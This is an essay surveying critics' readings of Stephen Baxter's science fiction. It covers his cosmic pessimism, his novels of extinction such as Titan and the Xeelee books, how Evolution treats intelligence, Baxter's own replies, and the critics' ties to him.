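# Stephen Baxter's critics on cosmic pessimism, extinction and intelligence, and his replies

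## What has Baxter written, and who has judged it?

Stephen Baxter (born 1957) is a British science fiction writer who has published more than fifty novels since 1991, counting collaborations and books for younger readers. His novels often span millions or billions of years, and many end with humanity extinct, defeated or changed beyond recognition. Critics have mostly admired their scale, but have argued about how dark the outlook is, how little human intelligence seems to count for in the long run, and whether the characters are more than observers of the universe's end.

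Baxter studied mathematics at Cambridge and engineering at Southampton, then taught mathematics and physics and worked in information technology before becoming a full-time writer in 1995, according to the British Council's *Stephen Baxter*. His doctorate was in aeronautical engineering. In a 1999 interview on his official website, he told the reviewer Tanya Brown that the detail of research drove him crazy and that the bigger picture appealed to him more. He began sending stories to magazines when he was about sixteen, and his first published story, "The Xeelee Flower", appeared in the British magazine *Interzone* in spring 1987.

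Baxter told Brown that the Xeelee of that title were just convenient off-stage aliens to prop up an action plot. His next story had humans of the far future losing to superior aliens. He realised that if those aliens were also the Xeelee, he had the beginning and the end of a cosmic saga. So he knew that humanity would lose before he had published any novel in what became the Xeelee Sequence, his main future history (an invented chronology that many stories share).

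These are Baxter's main groups of books, with dates from the checklist in *Baxter, Stephen*, the critic John Clute's entry in the SF Encyclopedia.

| Books | Dates | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Xeelee Sequence: *Raft*, *Timelike Infinity*, *Flux*, *Ring*, *Vacuum Diagrams* | 1991–1997 | Humanity spreads into space and fights the far more advanced Xeelee |
| NASA novels: *Voyage*, *Titan*, *Moonseed* | 1996–1998 | Three unconnected stories about the American space programme |
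| Manifold: *Time*, *Space*, *Origin* | 1999–2001 | Three approaches to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent aliens seem likely to exist yet nobody has found a sign of them |
| *Evolution* | 2002 | The primate line from the age of the dinosaurs to the far future |
| Destiny's Children: *Coalescent*, *Exultant*, *Transcendent*, *Resplendent* | 2003–2006 | A return to the Xeelee universe, with more biology in it |
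| *Flood*, *Ark* | 2008–2009 | The sea covers the Earth, and a few people leave by starship |
| Northland: *Stone Spring*, *Bronze Summer*, *Iron Winter* | 2010–2012 | An alternate history that starts with Stone Age people holding back the North Sea |
| *Galaxias*, *The Thousand Earths*, *Creation Node*, *Fortress Sol*, *Hearthspace* | 2021–2025 | Separate novels; in *Fortress Sol* humanity hides from the rest of the universe |

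The table omits much of Baxter's work, including collaborations with Arthur C. Clarke and Terry Pratchett and two further Xeelee novels in 2017 and 2018. His most honoured book is *The Time Ships* (1995), a sequel to H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* that Wells's estate approved. It won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award and the Philip K. Dick Award.

Baxter moved from one group of books to the next partly out of restlessness and partly because of the market. By the time he assembled *Vacuum Diagrams*, he felt he had left himself few options. His publishers wanted science fiction that newcomers could follow. He told Brown that he had come to think this a worthy aim, and that the best way to meet it was to start near the present and move outward. *Evolution* changed his direction again. In the interview that opens Vector (2011), an issue of the British Science Fiction Association's critical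 journal mostly about his work, he called writing that book an education in the meaning of time.

### Three terms

He meant deep time, the scale of geology, evolution and cosmology, which runs from millions of years upward. Baxter says in the interview that three million years, the age of the Galapagos, is too short to turn a cormorant into a penguin, but sixty million years will turn "a squirrelly thing" into an elephant or a whale. Even a hundred thousand years is a sizeable part of the time our species has existed, so a government that tries to run a war for that long, as one does in Destiny's Children, is trying to stop its soldiers from evolving into something other than human. Baxter admits that he used million-year wars in his earlier books without thinking hard about what they meant.

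Writers of hard science fiction intend their invented worlds to be plausible extrapolations from known science. Their premises can still be very strange, because the discipline lies in working out the consequences. *Raft* is set in a universe with enormously stronger gravity, and Baxter explores what living there would do to human migrants. The characters of *Flux* are about ten microns tall and live inside a neutron star. Baxter argues that the better a story's roots in science, the more plausible its picture of another possible world. He adds that readers cannot feel the truth of a scientific idea until somebody has made a story out of it.

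His example of a writer who did so is Wells, whose *The Time Machine* conveyed "the bleak grandeur of evolution". Wells also stands at the head of the scientific romance, the British tradition that runs through Olaf Stapledon to Clarke and sets human beings against long evolutionary and cosmic perspectives. ("Romance" here has its older sense of a tale of marvels.) Scientific romance overlaps with hard science fiction, and *Evolution* belongs to both, but the "hard" label refers only to how a writer handles the science. An American story in which a clever engineer saves the ship can be hard science fiction without taking the long perspective of scientific romance.

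### Clute's portrait

In his entry, last updated in November 2025, Clute places Baxter firmly in the British tradition. He calls Baxter "almost certainly the premier current author of the Scientific Romance" and names four traits that he says Baxter shares with Wells, Stapledon and Clarke.

Baxter tells his stories on an evolutionary timescale, often following a lineage in which a single life is one episode. *Evolution* has nineteen such episodes. Clute compares the way it treats its characters to the way a man with a microscope studies the creatures in a drop of water. He takes the image from the opening of *The War of the Worlds*, where Wells uses it to describe how the Martians watched us.

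Clute also finds Baxter pessimistic about the chance that the human race will triumph, on Earth or away from it. Humanity could fail to triumph without dying out, as in *Fortress Sol*, where it survives in hiding but has plainly not won.

The third trait is discomfort with the Competent Man, the stock hero of twentieth-century American hard science fiction, most familiar from Robert Heinlein's novels. He can mend the engine, win the argument and lead the colony, and his skill decides the plot. Baxter's nearest equivalent is Michael Poole, the wormhole engineer who recurs through the Xeelee books, whom Baxter has described as "heroic but somewhat deranged". Clute's portrait needs some qualification here. In Vector, Simon Bradshaw finds that the NASA novels steadily admire engineers who improvise under pressure, and in the same issue Jonathan McCalmont points out that the early Xeelee heroes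 are scientifically minded outsiders at odds with superstition and vested interests. Baxter writes plenty of competent people but withholds the usual reward for competence. In *Voyage*, NASA sacrifices most of its other exploration to put a crew on Mars, and then has nowhere to go next.

Finally, Clute says Baxter has a sweet tooth for the "eschatological climax". Eschatology is the branch of theology that deals with last things, so this means Baxter likes to finish stories with the end of a world, a species or the universe. Such an ending need not be annihilation, since Clute's cross-references include the Omega Point, the idea that all mind converges at the end of time, and Transcendence, in which humans or their descendants pass into a higher and often bodiless form of mind. He later describes transcendence as the standard conclusion to any substantial Baxter story.

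These traits are more connected than they look in a list. In a story that spans five hundred million years, no species is likely to stay dominant throughout, no individual's skill will still matter at the end, and few events except the end of everything will be large enough to serve as a climax. Much of what critics attribute to Baxter's temperament may follow from the timescale, although he chose that timescale himself.

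(Two slips in Clute's text can mislead. He gives the Xeelee hero's name as Stephen Poole, and he calls the first Northland novel *Stone Summer*, although his own checklist has *Stone Spring*.)

### The critics

The Baxter issue of *Vector*, no. 265, dated Winter 2011, contains the interview and eight essays. McCalmont reads the early Xeelee books as stories of humanity's search for a place in a universe without gods. Gary K. Wolfe asks how stories about people can deal with events on a cosmic scale, and Adam Roberts discusses a related problem by examining Baxter's habit of joining stories into novels and novels into series. Niall Harrison, the journal's features editor, writes on *Evolution*, and Andy Sawyer on *Stone Spring*. Tony Keen, a historian, checks the Roman and medieval episodes of the Time's Tapestry novels (2006–2008) against the historical record. Graham Sleight argues that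 readers who know Baxter only as Clarke's heir overlook how funny he can be.

Among academics, Nicholas Ruddick discusses Baxter's *Evolution* at the end of *The Fire in the Stone* (2009), his study of fiction about prehistoric humans. Harrison and Sawyer also discuss the novel in their essays. In the United States, criticism of Baxter has appeared mainly in *Locus*, the field's trade magazine, where Wolfe reviews, and the *New York Review of Science Fiction*.

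Reviews of Baxter's work have appeared online since at least 1995, when Leeper's *Review of ANTI-ICE by Stephen Baxter* was posted to Usenet. Leeper described the steampunk novel as three-quarters "mechanical whiz-bang science fiction" and one-quarter political philosophy. Alan Brown (2018) revisited *Vacuum Diagrams* in *Hard Science, Dizzying Scope*, part of a series on classic science fiction. The review of *Galaxias* in SFcrowsnest's *Stephen Baxter* ranks him among Britain's finest living writers of hard science fiction. The most hostile of these reviewers is James Nicoll, who wrote in a 1998 Usenet post, preserved on the York web page *Books : reviews*, that he would not be surprised if reading *Titan* caused birth defects.

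*Foundation*, the British journal of the Science Fiction Foundation, has a longer connection with Baxter, who appears in it as often as a contributor as he does as a subject. The bibliographic database Author Wars lists reviews of *The Time Ships* by the biologist Jack Cohen (no. 65, autumn 1995) and of *Time* by the critic David Langford (no. 77, autumn 1999). Keen added an essay on alternate Roman Empires in Baxter and two other novelists (no. 102, 2008). Author Wars also lists Baxter's own contributions. In no. 69 (spring 1997), he wrote half of a "Foundation Forum" on the logic of time travel, with Joan-Pau Rubiés, and reviewed *Encounter with Tiber*, a novel by the astronaut Buzz Aldrin and John Barnes. He reviewed Ronald Wright's novel *A Scientific Romance* in summer 1998 and wrote an autobiographical essay, "A Child of the Urban Singularity", for no. 98 (autumn 2006). Keen describes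 that essay as a history of Roby, the town where Baxter grew up. For the other pieces the database gives only authors, titles and dates, so it doesn't show what Cohen and Langford thought of the novels. Sawyer's piece on *Stone Spring* is headed "Foundation Favourites", but that is the name of his regular column in *Vector*.

### How independent are they?

Most of these people knew Baxter, and several had worked with him. He was president of the British Science Fiction Association when its journal devoted the issue to him. The members had elected him in June 2008 to succeed Clarke, and he had been vice president since 1999, according to the news archive on his official website. The association had also published his essay collection *Omegatropic* in 2001. The contents page of Vector (2012), no. 269, lists his regular column, "Resonances", two pages before Sawyer's. The biographical article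 *Baxter, Stephen 1957–* says he has written for *Vector*, *Foundation* and the *New York Review of Science Fiction*, all of which might review him.

The personal ties are just as close. Roberts begins his essay with emails he and Baxter exchanged about the 2009 Arthur C. Clarke Award. Bradshaw had written two stories with him. Baxter calls Cohen a "good friend" in the interview, and he met Langford at his first convention. When Brown asked him in 1999 who his favourite critic was, he answered "probably" Wolfe, adding that Wolfe did not always give him rave reviews. The journals share staff as well. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Foundation* lists Sleight as its editor for nos. 101 to 115, Sawyer as a reviews editor from no. 65 to no. 129, and Clute as an earlier reviews editor.

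None of this was hidden, since *Vector* lists its president on the masthead and Bradshaw discloses the joint stories in a note. Friendship also did not stop contributors from criticising Baxter. McCalmont calls *Flux* a "wheezing and bloated monstrosity". Keen points out that Baxter makes the emperor Vespasian's father an Asian farmer, when he was an Italian who collected taxes in Asia. Wolfe thinks the story "No More Stories" leaves its reader feeling manipulated. But these criticisms are of single books and stories, and no contributor argues that Baxter's whole project is a mistake. A special issue about a serving president is an unlikely place to find that argument.

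The tie to Baxter matters most in Bradshaw's case. He quotes Nicoll's attack on *Titan* and suggests that much of the hostility was a reaction to the book's cynicism and its characters' ordeals. He may well be right, but he is Baxter's co-author. Nicoll had no visible reason to spare Baxter, but his post gives no reasons for its verdict, so his independence is of little use in judging the novel. Ruddick is better placed, since he was published by a university press and Baxter is one of many novelists in his subject. So is McCalmont, who had already reviewed all four Time's Tapestry novels for the online magazine *Strange Horizons* and mentions no connection with Baxter. His essay goes further than any other in the issue on the emptiness of Baxter's universe.

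## How bleak do critics find his universe, and does he accept the charge?

In his Vector essay "No Coming Home", McCalmont reads the first four Xeelee novels as a series of failed attempts to undo what the sociologist Max Weber called the disenchantment of the world. He begins with Dante, whose universe was finite and moved by love, and gave human beings a part to play. Science ended belief in that universe. In each novel people try a new way to recover what was lost, and their repeated failure is bleaker than humanity's defeat by the Xeelee.

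### Four attempts to find a place

The characters in *Raft* try to face the universe by appreciating its beauty. Rees, a young miner, escapes back-breaking work for the Raft, where the descendants of a starship's crew have turned the ship's division of labour into hereditary castes. The nebula they live in is dying, and they can't save themselves until Rees gets them to look up from their quarrels over rank. The view is gorgeous, with flying trees and sky wolves, but Rees also realises that other creatures are the true natives of this cosmos and that humans are "mere transient interlopers". McCalmont concludes that a sense of wonder can replace horror at the universe without making anyone feel at home in it.

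*Timelike Infinity* offers humanity a place in the universe first through great deeds and then through a theory. McCalmont takes the case for deeds from Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, in which humanity is of no account to the stars but has at least achieved something. Poole's wormholes are that kind of achievement, yet an alien species, the Qax, later enslaves humanity anyway. The theory comes from a cult called the Friends of Wigner, which believes that the universe developed consciousness in order to bring itself into being. Its members fly Stonehenge into the past through a wormhole and try to cause a catastrophe that would eliminate every possible history except the one they want. They fail, and leave at close to the speed of light to try again. McCalmont thinks that putting human minds at the centre of physics is empty talk, and gives us no firmer a place than admiring the view did.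 Only Poole gets what everybody is after. At the end of the universe he senses something vast beside him and feels like a child near its parent, but then it dissolves.

The humans of *Flux* try to matter by creating other beings. After a disturbance called a Glitch destroys her village inside the neutron star, Dura sets out into the wider world and learns that humans created her people as expendable weapon-makers for a war they cannot understand. Evolution gave human life no purpose, but humans can create beings who have one, and so earn a place in somebody's mythology. McCalmont finds this hollow, because a vital role in a meaningless war is still meaningless. Humans don't even get credit for it, since Dura's people have forgotten humanity's part in their creation and swear by the blood of the Xeelee.

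*Ring* arranges the scattered events of the earlier books into one chronology. McCalmont compares the result to sacred history, the sort of story (Norse, Christian or Marxist) that explains to believers why they suffer. The Xeelee take the place of the gods. Their advantage over older gods is that humans can attack them, and anyone who fights a god must be a mythical being too. So humanity fights them through the ages and loses. Travellers in *Ring* find traces of people who broke up their ships and held out, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years, waiting for a rescue that never came.

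The Xeelee do no better. They have spent billions of years rearranging galaxies, but they are losing to the photino birds, half-sentient creatures of dark matter. Young stars are liable to explode, so the birds are ageing every star as fast as they can, until only dull white dwarfs remain. The Xeelee can't stop them, so they leave the universe, as do the last humans. McCalmont finds the same loss in a single childhood. Lieserl, a girl who ages at enormous speed, makes an enemy of another child one day, and by the next has aged so much that she sees her enemy as just a kid.

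McCalmont concludes that "there is no meaning to be found in the universe", and that no discovery, engineering project, war or heroic act will put any there. But he says our lives are full of meaning, which comes from friends, acquaintances and the wider culture, and which we build rather than find. He ends with Candide's resolution, in Voltaire's novel, to cultivate his garden. Nobody would need to garden in Eden, so he takes the need to cultivate as proof that this world is not ours, but he thinks we can still make an oasis in it. The survivors in *Ring*, who have homes to build in a new universe, are starting such an oasis. He adds that readers who escape into Baxter's books can find there some of the meaning that eludes them elsewhere.

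This conclusion is more comforting than the argument that leads up to it, and the novels support it only in places. Earlier in the essay, McCalmont shows Baxter siding against people who hide from the universe in their social arrangements, such as the Raft's officers and the Friends of Wigner. McCalmont says that ignoring the world only changes the terms of the problem "on the sly", yet he then recommends "our own sheltered universes" as the answer. Perhaps the settlers in *Ring* differ because they know what they are retreating from. Still, McCalmont takes the bleak universe from Baxter and adds most of the consolation himself. His reading also rests almost entirely on four novels from 1991 to 1994, and he thinks Baxter made a mistake in reopening the story with Destiny's Children.

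McCalmont doesn't mean any of this as a complaint. He admires *Ring* enormously, and he thinks Baxter's universe is empty because ours is. A reviewer in At Boundary's Edge's *Book Review Hearthspace by Stephen Baxter* (2025) objects to readers who call the Xeelee novels "grimdark", a label for fiction that revels in cruelty and hopelessness. The reviewer says it isn't nihilistic to admit that the laws of physics can make the future look dim. That refutes the label but doesn't answer McCalmont's point. We can use physics to predict how the stars will end, but not to decide whether anything was worth doing in the meantime, which Baxter's characters keep failing to settle.

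### The quarrel over *Titan*

Unlike the Xeelee books, whose bleakness is about the universe, *Titan* (1997) is bleak about people, particularly Americans. A probe finds possible signs of life on Saturn's largest moon while NASA is falling apart. A small group at the agency uses leftover Apollo and shuttle hardware to mount a seven-year voyage to Titan. An Air Force pilot tries to shoot the crew down on their way to orbit. The next president, Xavier MacLachlan, cancels both the resupply flights and the plan to bring them home. Then a Chinese scheme involving an asteroid goes wrong and destroys everything on Earth. One astronaut, standing on a beach on Titan with a canister of seeds, wonders whether the only purpose of fifty thousand years of human life and death was to bring her there.

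Clute, in the SF Encyclopedia, finds a "deeply bleak vision" in *Titan* and thinks the doomed voyage does little to lighten it. Baxter called the novel "an angry book" in a 2001 interview that Bradshaw quotes.

Nicoll's attacks are the rudest. In the 1998 post on *Books*, he also says that if an asteroid were heading for Earth and another Baxter novel were on its way, he would campaign to let the asteroid hit. In 2000 he said that *Titan* was Tolstoy compared with *Silverhair*, Baxter's novel about mammoths, again without giving reasons. He comes closest to giving one in *Hard Science Made Stupid* (Nicoll, 2005), about the novella *Mayflower II*, which won a British Science Fiction Association award. After saying he is addicted to hard science fiction, he objects to the science of how Baxter's ship leaves the solar system and what it does afterwards, but does not complain about gloom.

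Elisabeth Carey, reviewing *Titan* for the New England Science Fiction Association, dislikes the novel because she can't believe it. She had called the politics of *Voyage* "depressingly realistic", and meant it as praise. She says she would enjoy a stupid right-wing villain if Baxter did him well, but MacLachlan is stupid in ways that don't follow from his ideology. He is a super-patriot, yet he hardly reacts when parts of the United States secede. She also objects that voters happily abandon five astronauts who are still sending back sound and pictures, and that nobody wonders what Japan thinks when China attacks Taiwan. Carey ends by hoping that Baxter will go back to writing about the far future, which suggests that his pessimism isn't what bothers her.

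Carey's review counts against, or at least complicates, Bradshaw's suggestion that much of the hostility was a reaction to the book's cynicism, because she finds implausible what he calls cynical. Bradshaw offers a partial answer, which is that the novel anticipated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, the end of the shuttle programme, Chinese astronauts and an aggressively right-wing presidency. He admits that none of these was a startling guess, and that Baxter picked *Columbia* partly because it was the oldest shuttle in the fleet. But Carey objected to how people behave between the headline events, not to the events themselves, so the accurate predictions don't answer her objection.

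Bradshaw's better defence is the ending. Four billion years later the Sun has swollen into a red giant, Titan has thawed, and ammonia-based creatures there revive two of the astronauts. He thinks this coda sets the suffering in a wider context without trivialising it. The universe may be indifferent, but it is so large and old that "in the end life and intelligence survives". Carey describes the same ending as one more insult, with noble aliens contrasted with ignoble humans. The aliens decide to seed other stars with life from both worlds before the Sun destroys theirs. Yet Carey notices that they almost certainly got the idea from the astronauts, who had deliberately seeded a lake on Titan with everything organic they had. So the woman with the canister did accomplish something. Bradshaw is right that life survives in *Titan*, but humanity does not, apart from the two astronauts the aliens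 revive.

### Floods, ice and hiding places

Baxter got over his anger with NASA, but he kept writing about disasters. Letson (2022) wrote in *Russell Letson Reviews The Thousand Earths by Stephen Baxter* that he "does love a comprehensive, apocalyptic disaster". In *Moonseed* alien nanotechnology consumes the Earth, and in *Flood* rising water submerges it.

Baxter's account in the Vector interview of how he came to write *Flood* suggests a practical motive more than a morbid imagination. He started with *Ark*. He had been reading about experiments that lock volunteers into a mock spacecraft, and watching *Big Brother*, and he imagined young people competing for places on a starship and then being stuck in a tank together for decades. They needed something to flee from, so he came up with a flood that drowns the world, and that idea grew into a novel of its own.

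Baxter takes the prospect of catastrophe seriously. He describes *Flood* and *Ark* as more or less metaphorical reflections on the likely reality of climate change. He hoped that the characters would never learn whether people had caused the flood, because part of the tragedy is that the flood destroys science before it can give an answer. Keen sees a similar concern in Baxter's historical novels, which repeatedly show a way of life collapsing (Celtic Britain, Anglo-Saxon England, Muslim Spain) and people trying to save what they can of it. He thinks Baxter is asking whether our own society is as safe as we assume.

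*Stone Spring* looks like the exception. Nine or ten thousand years ago, a community on the plain that joined Britain to Europe faces a rising sea, and a tsunami wrecks its settlement. Novu, a brick-maker from Jericho who came to Europe as a slave, repairs the causeway and then builds a dyke across the bay. Ana, who takes charge after the disaster, finds a way to organise labour on that scale without slavery. Sawyer calls the book "something of a feel-good novel", but he doubts that Baxter believes in permanent solutions. The receding water has already exposed the remains of an older drowned people, who are as lost to Ana's community as her community is to us. Sawyer says one could read the book as an alternate history in which humanity takes a better path, or as something that people really tried and failed at.

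He had only the first volume to judge by, but the rest of the trilogy supports his reading. By the late Middle Ages of this altered history the ice is returning, and Clute reports that the story "ends sombrely". Whether this counts as failure depends on when you judge it, because the dyke gave its builders several thousand years, far longer than any real civilisation has lasted.

In Clute's account in the SF Encyclopedia, the danger in Baxter's novels since 2021 is less that humanity will die out than that it will be confined. In *Galaxias*, something removes the Sun for twenty-four hours, possibly as a warning that humans are too immature to be let loose on the galaxy. Humanity responds by starting a project to move the solar system out of the galaxy, which will take many thousands of years. In *Creation Node*, a message appears at the edge of the solar system and conservative factions mishandle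 it, perhaps fatally. In *Fortress Sol*, humans hide for what Clute calls very good reasons. He says Baxter tells the story with some lightness, but that its message "necessarily lacks joy". He thinks Baxter is closing down the playground of his own earlier fiction.

Pierce (2025), in *Fortress Sol by Stephen Baxter*, enjoyed the same book more. Small objects fall into Neptune in 2198 and release a great deal of energy. Nobody knows what they want, or whether they want anything, and humanity panics. A thousand years later the solar system sits inside an enormous mask that makes it look destroyed from outside. Pierce calls the threat "perceived", and she is interested in how people would ever find out that it had passed, when those in power have little reason to ask. She found the young heroes' questioning "deeply satisfying". Clute sees humanity as locked in by the universe, but on Pierce's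 reading people have done much of the locking themselves, so they can change some of their situation.

The bleakness in *Hearthspace* (2025), most of which takes place on a slave ship, also comes from people. Mark Yon, in SFFWorld's *HEARTHSPACE by Stephen Baxter*, lists torture, rape, murder and mutilation, but still finds "a degree of positivity and hope" at the end. At Boundary's Edge goes further and says the novel is about how people survive horrors and move on. A less forgiving reader, in *Hearth Space by Stephen Baxter (2025)* (2026), complains that Baxter keeps returning to extreme cruelty, and that his characters voice the same outrage in nearly the same words until it loses its effect.

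### "A question of timescale"

Baxter has answered the charge of pessimism at least twice. In the 1999 interview on Stephen Baxter's official website, Brown suggested that his recent books had become more pessimistic. Baxter replied that he wasn't sure he had changed, because the Xeelee stories were already "pretty pessimistic", with humanity never working out what is going on and then losing. He came close to accepting the charge, but went on to say that optimism and pessimism depend on timescale. Saying we will be extinct in five years is surely pessimistic, while saying we will last five million sounds optimistic until you remember how long the universe will go on without us.

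The arithmetic supports him, up to a point. Baxter puts the age of our species at about a hundred thousand years, so another five million would be fifty times our span so far. Five million years is 0.0005 per cent of a trillion years, but Baxter says that the universe will last trillions of times longer than five million years, which brings the share below one part in a trillion. If the universe lasts forever, as he thinks it might, the share is zero for any finite run, whether five years or five billion, so the measure is no longer useful.

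Whether Baxter is a pessimist depends on the timescale, and over shorter ones he is fairly cheerful. He told Brown that the next century is probably the bottleneck. Population, food and water all seemed to him to be heading the wrong way, but he saw no limit if we get through and start moving off the Earth. He made much the same argument to James Palmer in a 2005 interview for *Strange Horizons*, saying that civilisation can keep growing without ruining the planet if we move mining and power generation into space, and that the alternative "could be awful". In Lightspeed's *Interview: Stephen Baxter* (2016) he called himself "fundamentally an optimist", citing as evidence that his generation had expected a nuclear war before they grew old and it hadn't come.

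Stephen Baxter's position hadn't changed by 2023, the date of the last interview listed in his official website's *news archive*. When Suffolk Libraries, in *Stephen Baxter* (2023), asked him about artificial intelligence, he called it "the latest doom-soon scenario" and said that climate change seemed much more urgent. He allowed that he might be a naive optimist. He added that science fiction doesn't have to be gloomy, citing Deirdra in the World Engines novels, who refuses to accept that a planetary collision will destroy the Earth and spends her life finding a way to prevent it. Letson had cited the first of those novels as a typical Baxter apocalypse. Both descriptions are fair, since the story includes both the threat of destruction and her effort to prevent it.

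Baxter also told Brown that turning forty had given him "a huge stab of pessimism", including his first clear sense that he would die. That can't account for *Titan*, because he turned forty in November 1997 and the book's afterword is dated January of that year.

Baxter's reply about timescales doesn't answer McCalmont, whose objection was not that humanity's run is too short. The Xeelee had billions of years and were as lost as we are. If five million years of human history would be pointless, it is hard to see how five billion would help.

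### Cold consolation

Baxter's other reply addresses the charge more directly. At the end of the 2010 interview in Vector, Harrison said that *Stone Spring* had moved him and asked whether Baxter was mellowing. "Mellowing?! Pah!" said Baxter, and put it down to ageing. He thought there had always been hope in his work, though some of it was "kind of transcendental", as in *Titan* or *Time*. Knowing that their descendants will become godlike may be a cold consolation for humans facing extinction, he said, "but it's a consolation nonetheless".

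Baxter named Clarke's *Childhood's End* as a big influence, and his account of it in Lightspeed shows why he might find the idea bearable. Humanity is about to evolve into a higher form, and Clarke tells the story through a mother who loses her son to the change. Baxter says this resonates because you lose your children when they grow up anyway. Parents put up with that, and many are proud of it, but they usually expect to still be able to talk to the grown child, which the parents in *Childhood's End* cannot do.

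The word "descendants" is also a loose fit for some of the heirs in Baxter's own examples. The inheritors in *Titan* are ammonia creatures that evolved on another world, plus whatever grows from the seeds they send out. In *Time* humanity sacrifices itself for later races in other universes, whom Baxter calls "our metaphorical children". Both endings can give real comfort to a reader who wants minds of any kind to exist, but very little to one who cares about human beings, their languages or their grandchildren.

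Baxter had already tried something like this consolation in *Flux*, and McCalmont thought it failed. But in that novel the makers wanted their creations to give them a place in a mythology, and the creations forgot them. Baxter's reply doesn't depend on anyone remembering us, because if our successors' lives are good in themselves, it was worth leading up to them. McCalmont could still object that their lives will be grander than ours but just as pointless, as the Xeelee's were. The reply doesn't rule this out, because Baxter makes our descendants godlike without explaining what they have to live for.

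In the same answer, Baxter added, almost in passing, that qualities like patience and kindness had come to seem more valuable as he got older. This is the closest he comes to McCalmont's garden, though he wasn't offering it as a defence. Unlike the godlike descendants, patience and kindness don't depend on how the universe turns out.

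## Does his fiction treat intelligence as fragile?

Baxter's consolation for extinction is that our descendants will become godlike, which assumes that they will go on thinking. In *Evolution*, they stop reasoning long before the final episode, set five hundred million years from now, when what remains of humanity lives in symbiosis with ancient trees under a red, dying sun.

Read alone, that novel might suggest that Baxter thinks intelligence is fragile. "Fragile" could mean at least four things here: that intelligence arises only by luck, that it takes so much to maintain that a species can lose it, that it harms the creatures that have it, or that it is so rare in the universe that one accident could end it everywhere. Intelligence could be rare but hard to destroy, for example, so a critic who finds one of these ideas in Baxter hasn't shown that the others are there too. In the SF Encyclopedia,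 Clute writes of humanity's "fragile expansionist hopes", but he is describing its chances against the Xeelee, not its intelligence.

### From Purga to the trees

Baxter told Harrison in Vector's *That Cosmological Feeling* (2011) that he got the idea for *Evolution* from watching Raquel Welch in *One Million Years BC*. He thought a story about our real ancestors in the time of the dinosaurs might make a fun children's book, and then it grew. The finished novel has three parts, "Ancestors", "Humans" and "Descendants", and a framing story about the palaeontologist Joan Useb, who is running a scientific conference in 2031. These are some of the novel's main characters, with dates from Harrison's essay "Baxter's People" in the same issue.

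| Character | When | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Purga | 65 million years ago | A rodent-like early primate |
| Plesi | 63 million years ago | A tree-dweller |
| Noth | 51 million years ago | Something like a lemur |
| Roamer | 32 million years ago | Something like a monkey |
| Capo | 5 million years ago | A true ape |
| Far | 1.5 million years ago | A walking hominid who looks human but doesn't think like one |
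| Mother | 60,000 years ago | The first person with a fully human inner life |
| The last post-humans | 500 million years ahead | Partners of the trees |

About 565 million years pass between Purga and the trees, and the time from Mother to the present is about 0.01 per cent of that. If a six-hundred-page book gave every century equal space, the time from Mother to today would fill two or three lines. Baxter gives hominids somewhat less than half the book. Harrison calls this a distortion and thinks it may be a concession to readers who want characters like themselves.

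But a short existence doesn't make intelligence fragile. We have had it for sixty thousand years so far, and we can't tell from that when it will end. Why it starts and ends in Baxter's fiction matters more.

Luck plays a large part in how intelligence begins. A comet kills the dinosaurs, and Purga survives it. Baxter also imagines a culture of tool-using dinosaurs that lived eighty million years before her and did not last. The patchy fossil record leaves him free to invent them. Mother's peculiar mind becomes useful only because the climate is changing.

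The narration, however, makes our arrival sound settled from the beginning, as a lottery winner's biography can make buying the ticket sound like destiny. When Purga first appears, the narrator tells us that every human ever born will descend from her children. Nicholas Whyte, posting as nwhyte in *Evolution by Stephen Baxter*, complains of too many asides along the lines of "little did they know how significant this would be". Whyte also thinks the single line of descent is broken, since Joan can't be descended from the dinosaurs or the first New World monkeys and is probably not an ancestor of the post-humans. He counts this as a flaw, and it is one in the novel's construction. But it helps the case for luck, because it leaves the novel full of creatures whose lines might have led to somebody like Joan and didn't.

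Harrison is more interested in whether there was ever a clean break between animals and us. Ruddick, whom he quotes, describes *Evolution* as prehistoric fiction up to the present day and science fiction after that. Ruddick ends prehistory with the invention of writing. Harrison objects that this treats everything after writing as different in kind from everything before it. He prefers the historian Daniel Lord Smail's idea of a deep history that starts with the first humans in Africa, and he thinks Baxter extends it further back, to the animals we came from. On this reading, humans are "only one more channel in the estuary of life". Yet Harrison also calls Mother the fulcrum of the novel and says it is hard to overstate how much she changes. These views are compatible if a small change in a brain can have enormous effects, which is roughly what happens to her.

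### Mother's gift

Mother, a thirty-year-old loner in a band of North African hunter-gatherers, is devoted to her son and frightens everybody else. She has migraines and symptoms that resemble schizophrenia. She can also see networks of cause and effect that nobody before her could see. This ability lets her invent better ways to hunt and speak some of the first sentences, ending seventy thousand years in which people invented almost nothing.

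Then her son dies of a wasting illness. She reasons that an ostrich falls because a hunter has willed it, so somebody must have willed her son's death too. She decides who it was, takes revenge, and persuades the others that she has saved them from a murderer. Before long she sees intentions everywhere, and the rivers, the animals, the sun and the moon are all people to be dealt with. Her followers come to believe in a life after death, so they fear dying less and fight more recklessly. Harrison points out that the same habit works in reverse, because "if you can believe things are people, you can believe people are things".

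According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Evolution*, Baxter selects empathy as the trait that defines true humanity. In Harrison's account of the novel, primate brains grow because primates need to work out what others will do, but understanding their own group comes with hostility to everybody outside it. He concludes that Baxter sees humanity as "in some sense fundamentally insane", and that this view runs through many of his other books.

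This is fragility in the sense of harm, one of the four meanings, and Harrison makes a strong case that *Evolution* treats intelligence this way. Mother's mistake was to see a will behind events that had none, and Harrison's other examples vary in how well they match it. In *Ark*, a man on the long voyage seems to make a similar mistake when he persuades himself that his existence is a computer simulation. The early Xeelee novels fit less well because somebody in them really is tampering with the stars, so a character who saw a will behind the ageing of the Sun would be right.

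Harrison also allows that Mother's gift for tracing causes helps us resist her error. He says the sciences of deep time are among our best tools for doing so, and a palaeontologist like Joan traces causes just as Mother did, with better evidence. At the end of the novel, her daughter complains that Joan's view of life is godless. Joan answers that there may still be room for a God, but asks whether the story isn't wonderful enough on its own. Harrison thinks it is, but admits that the choice between Joan's outlook and Mother's may come down to which kind of story we prefer.

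### Why the descendants stop thinking

In *Evolution*, people begin to revert to older ways of living long before their brains shrink. Almost ten thousand years ago, farming and the first cities restore the male hierarchies that hunter-gatherers had briefly escaped, and the narrator describes humans "slipping comfortably into the ways of a mindless past". Some time after our own era, British soldiers who expected to hibernate for a few decades wake to a world they can't recognize. From then on, in Harrison's words, successive generations shed intelligence "as an unsustainable indulgence".

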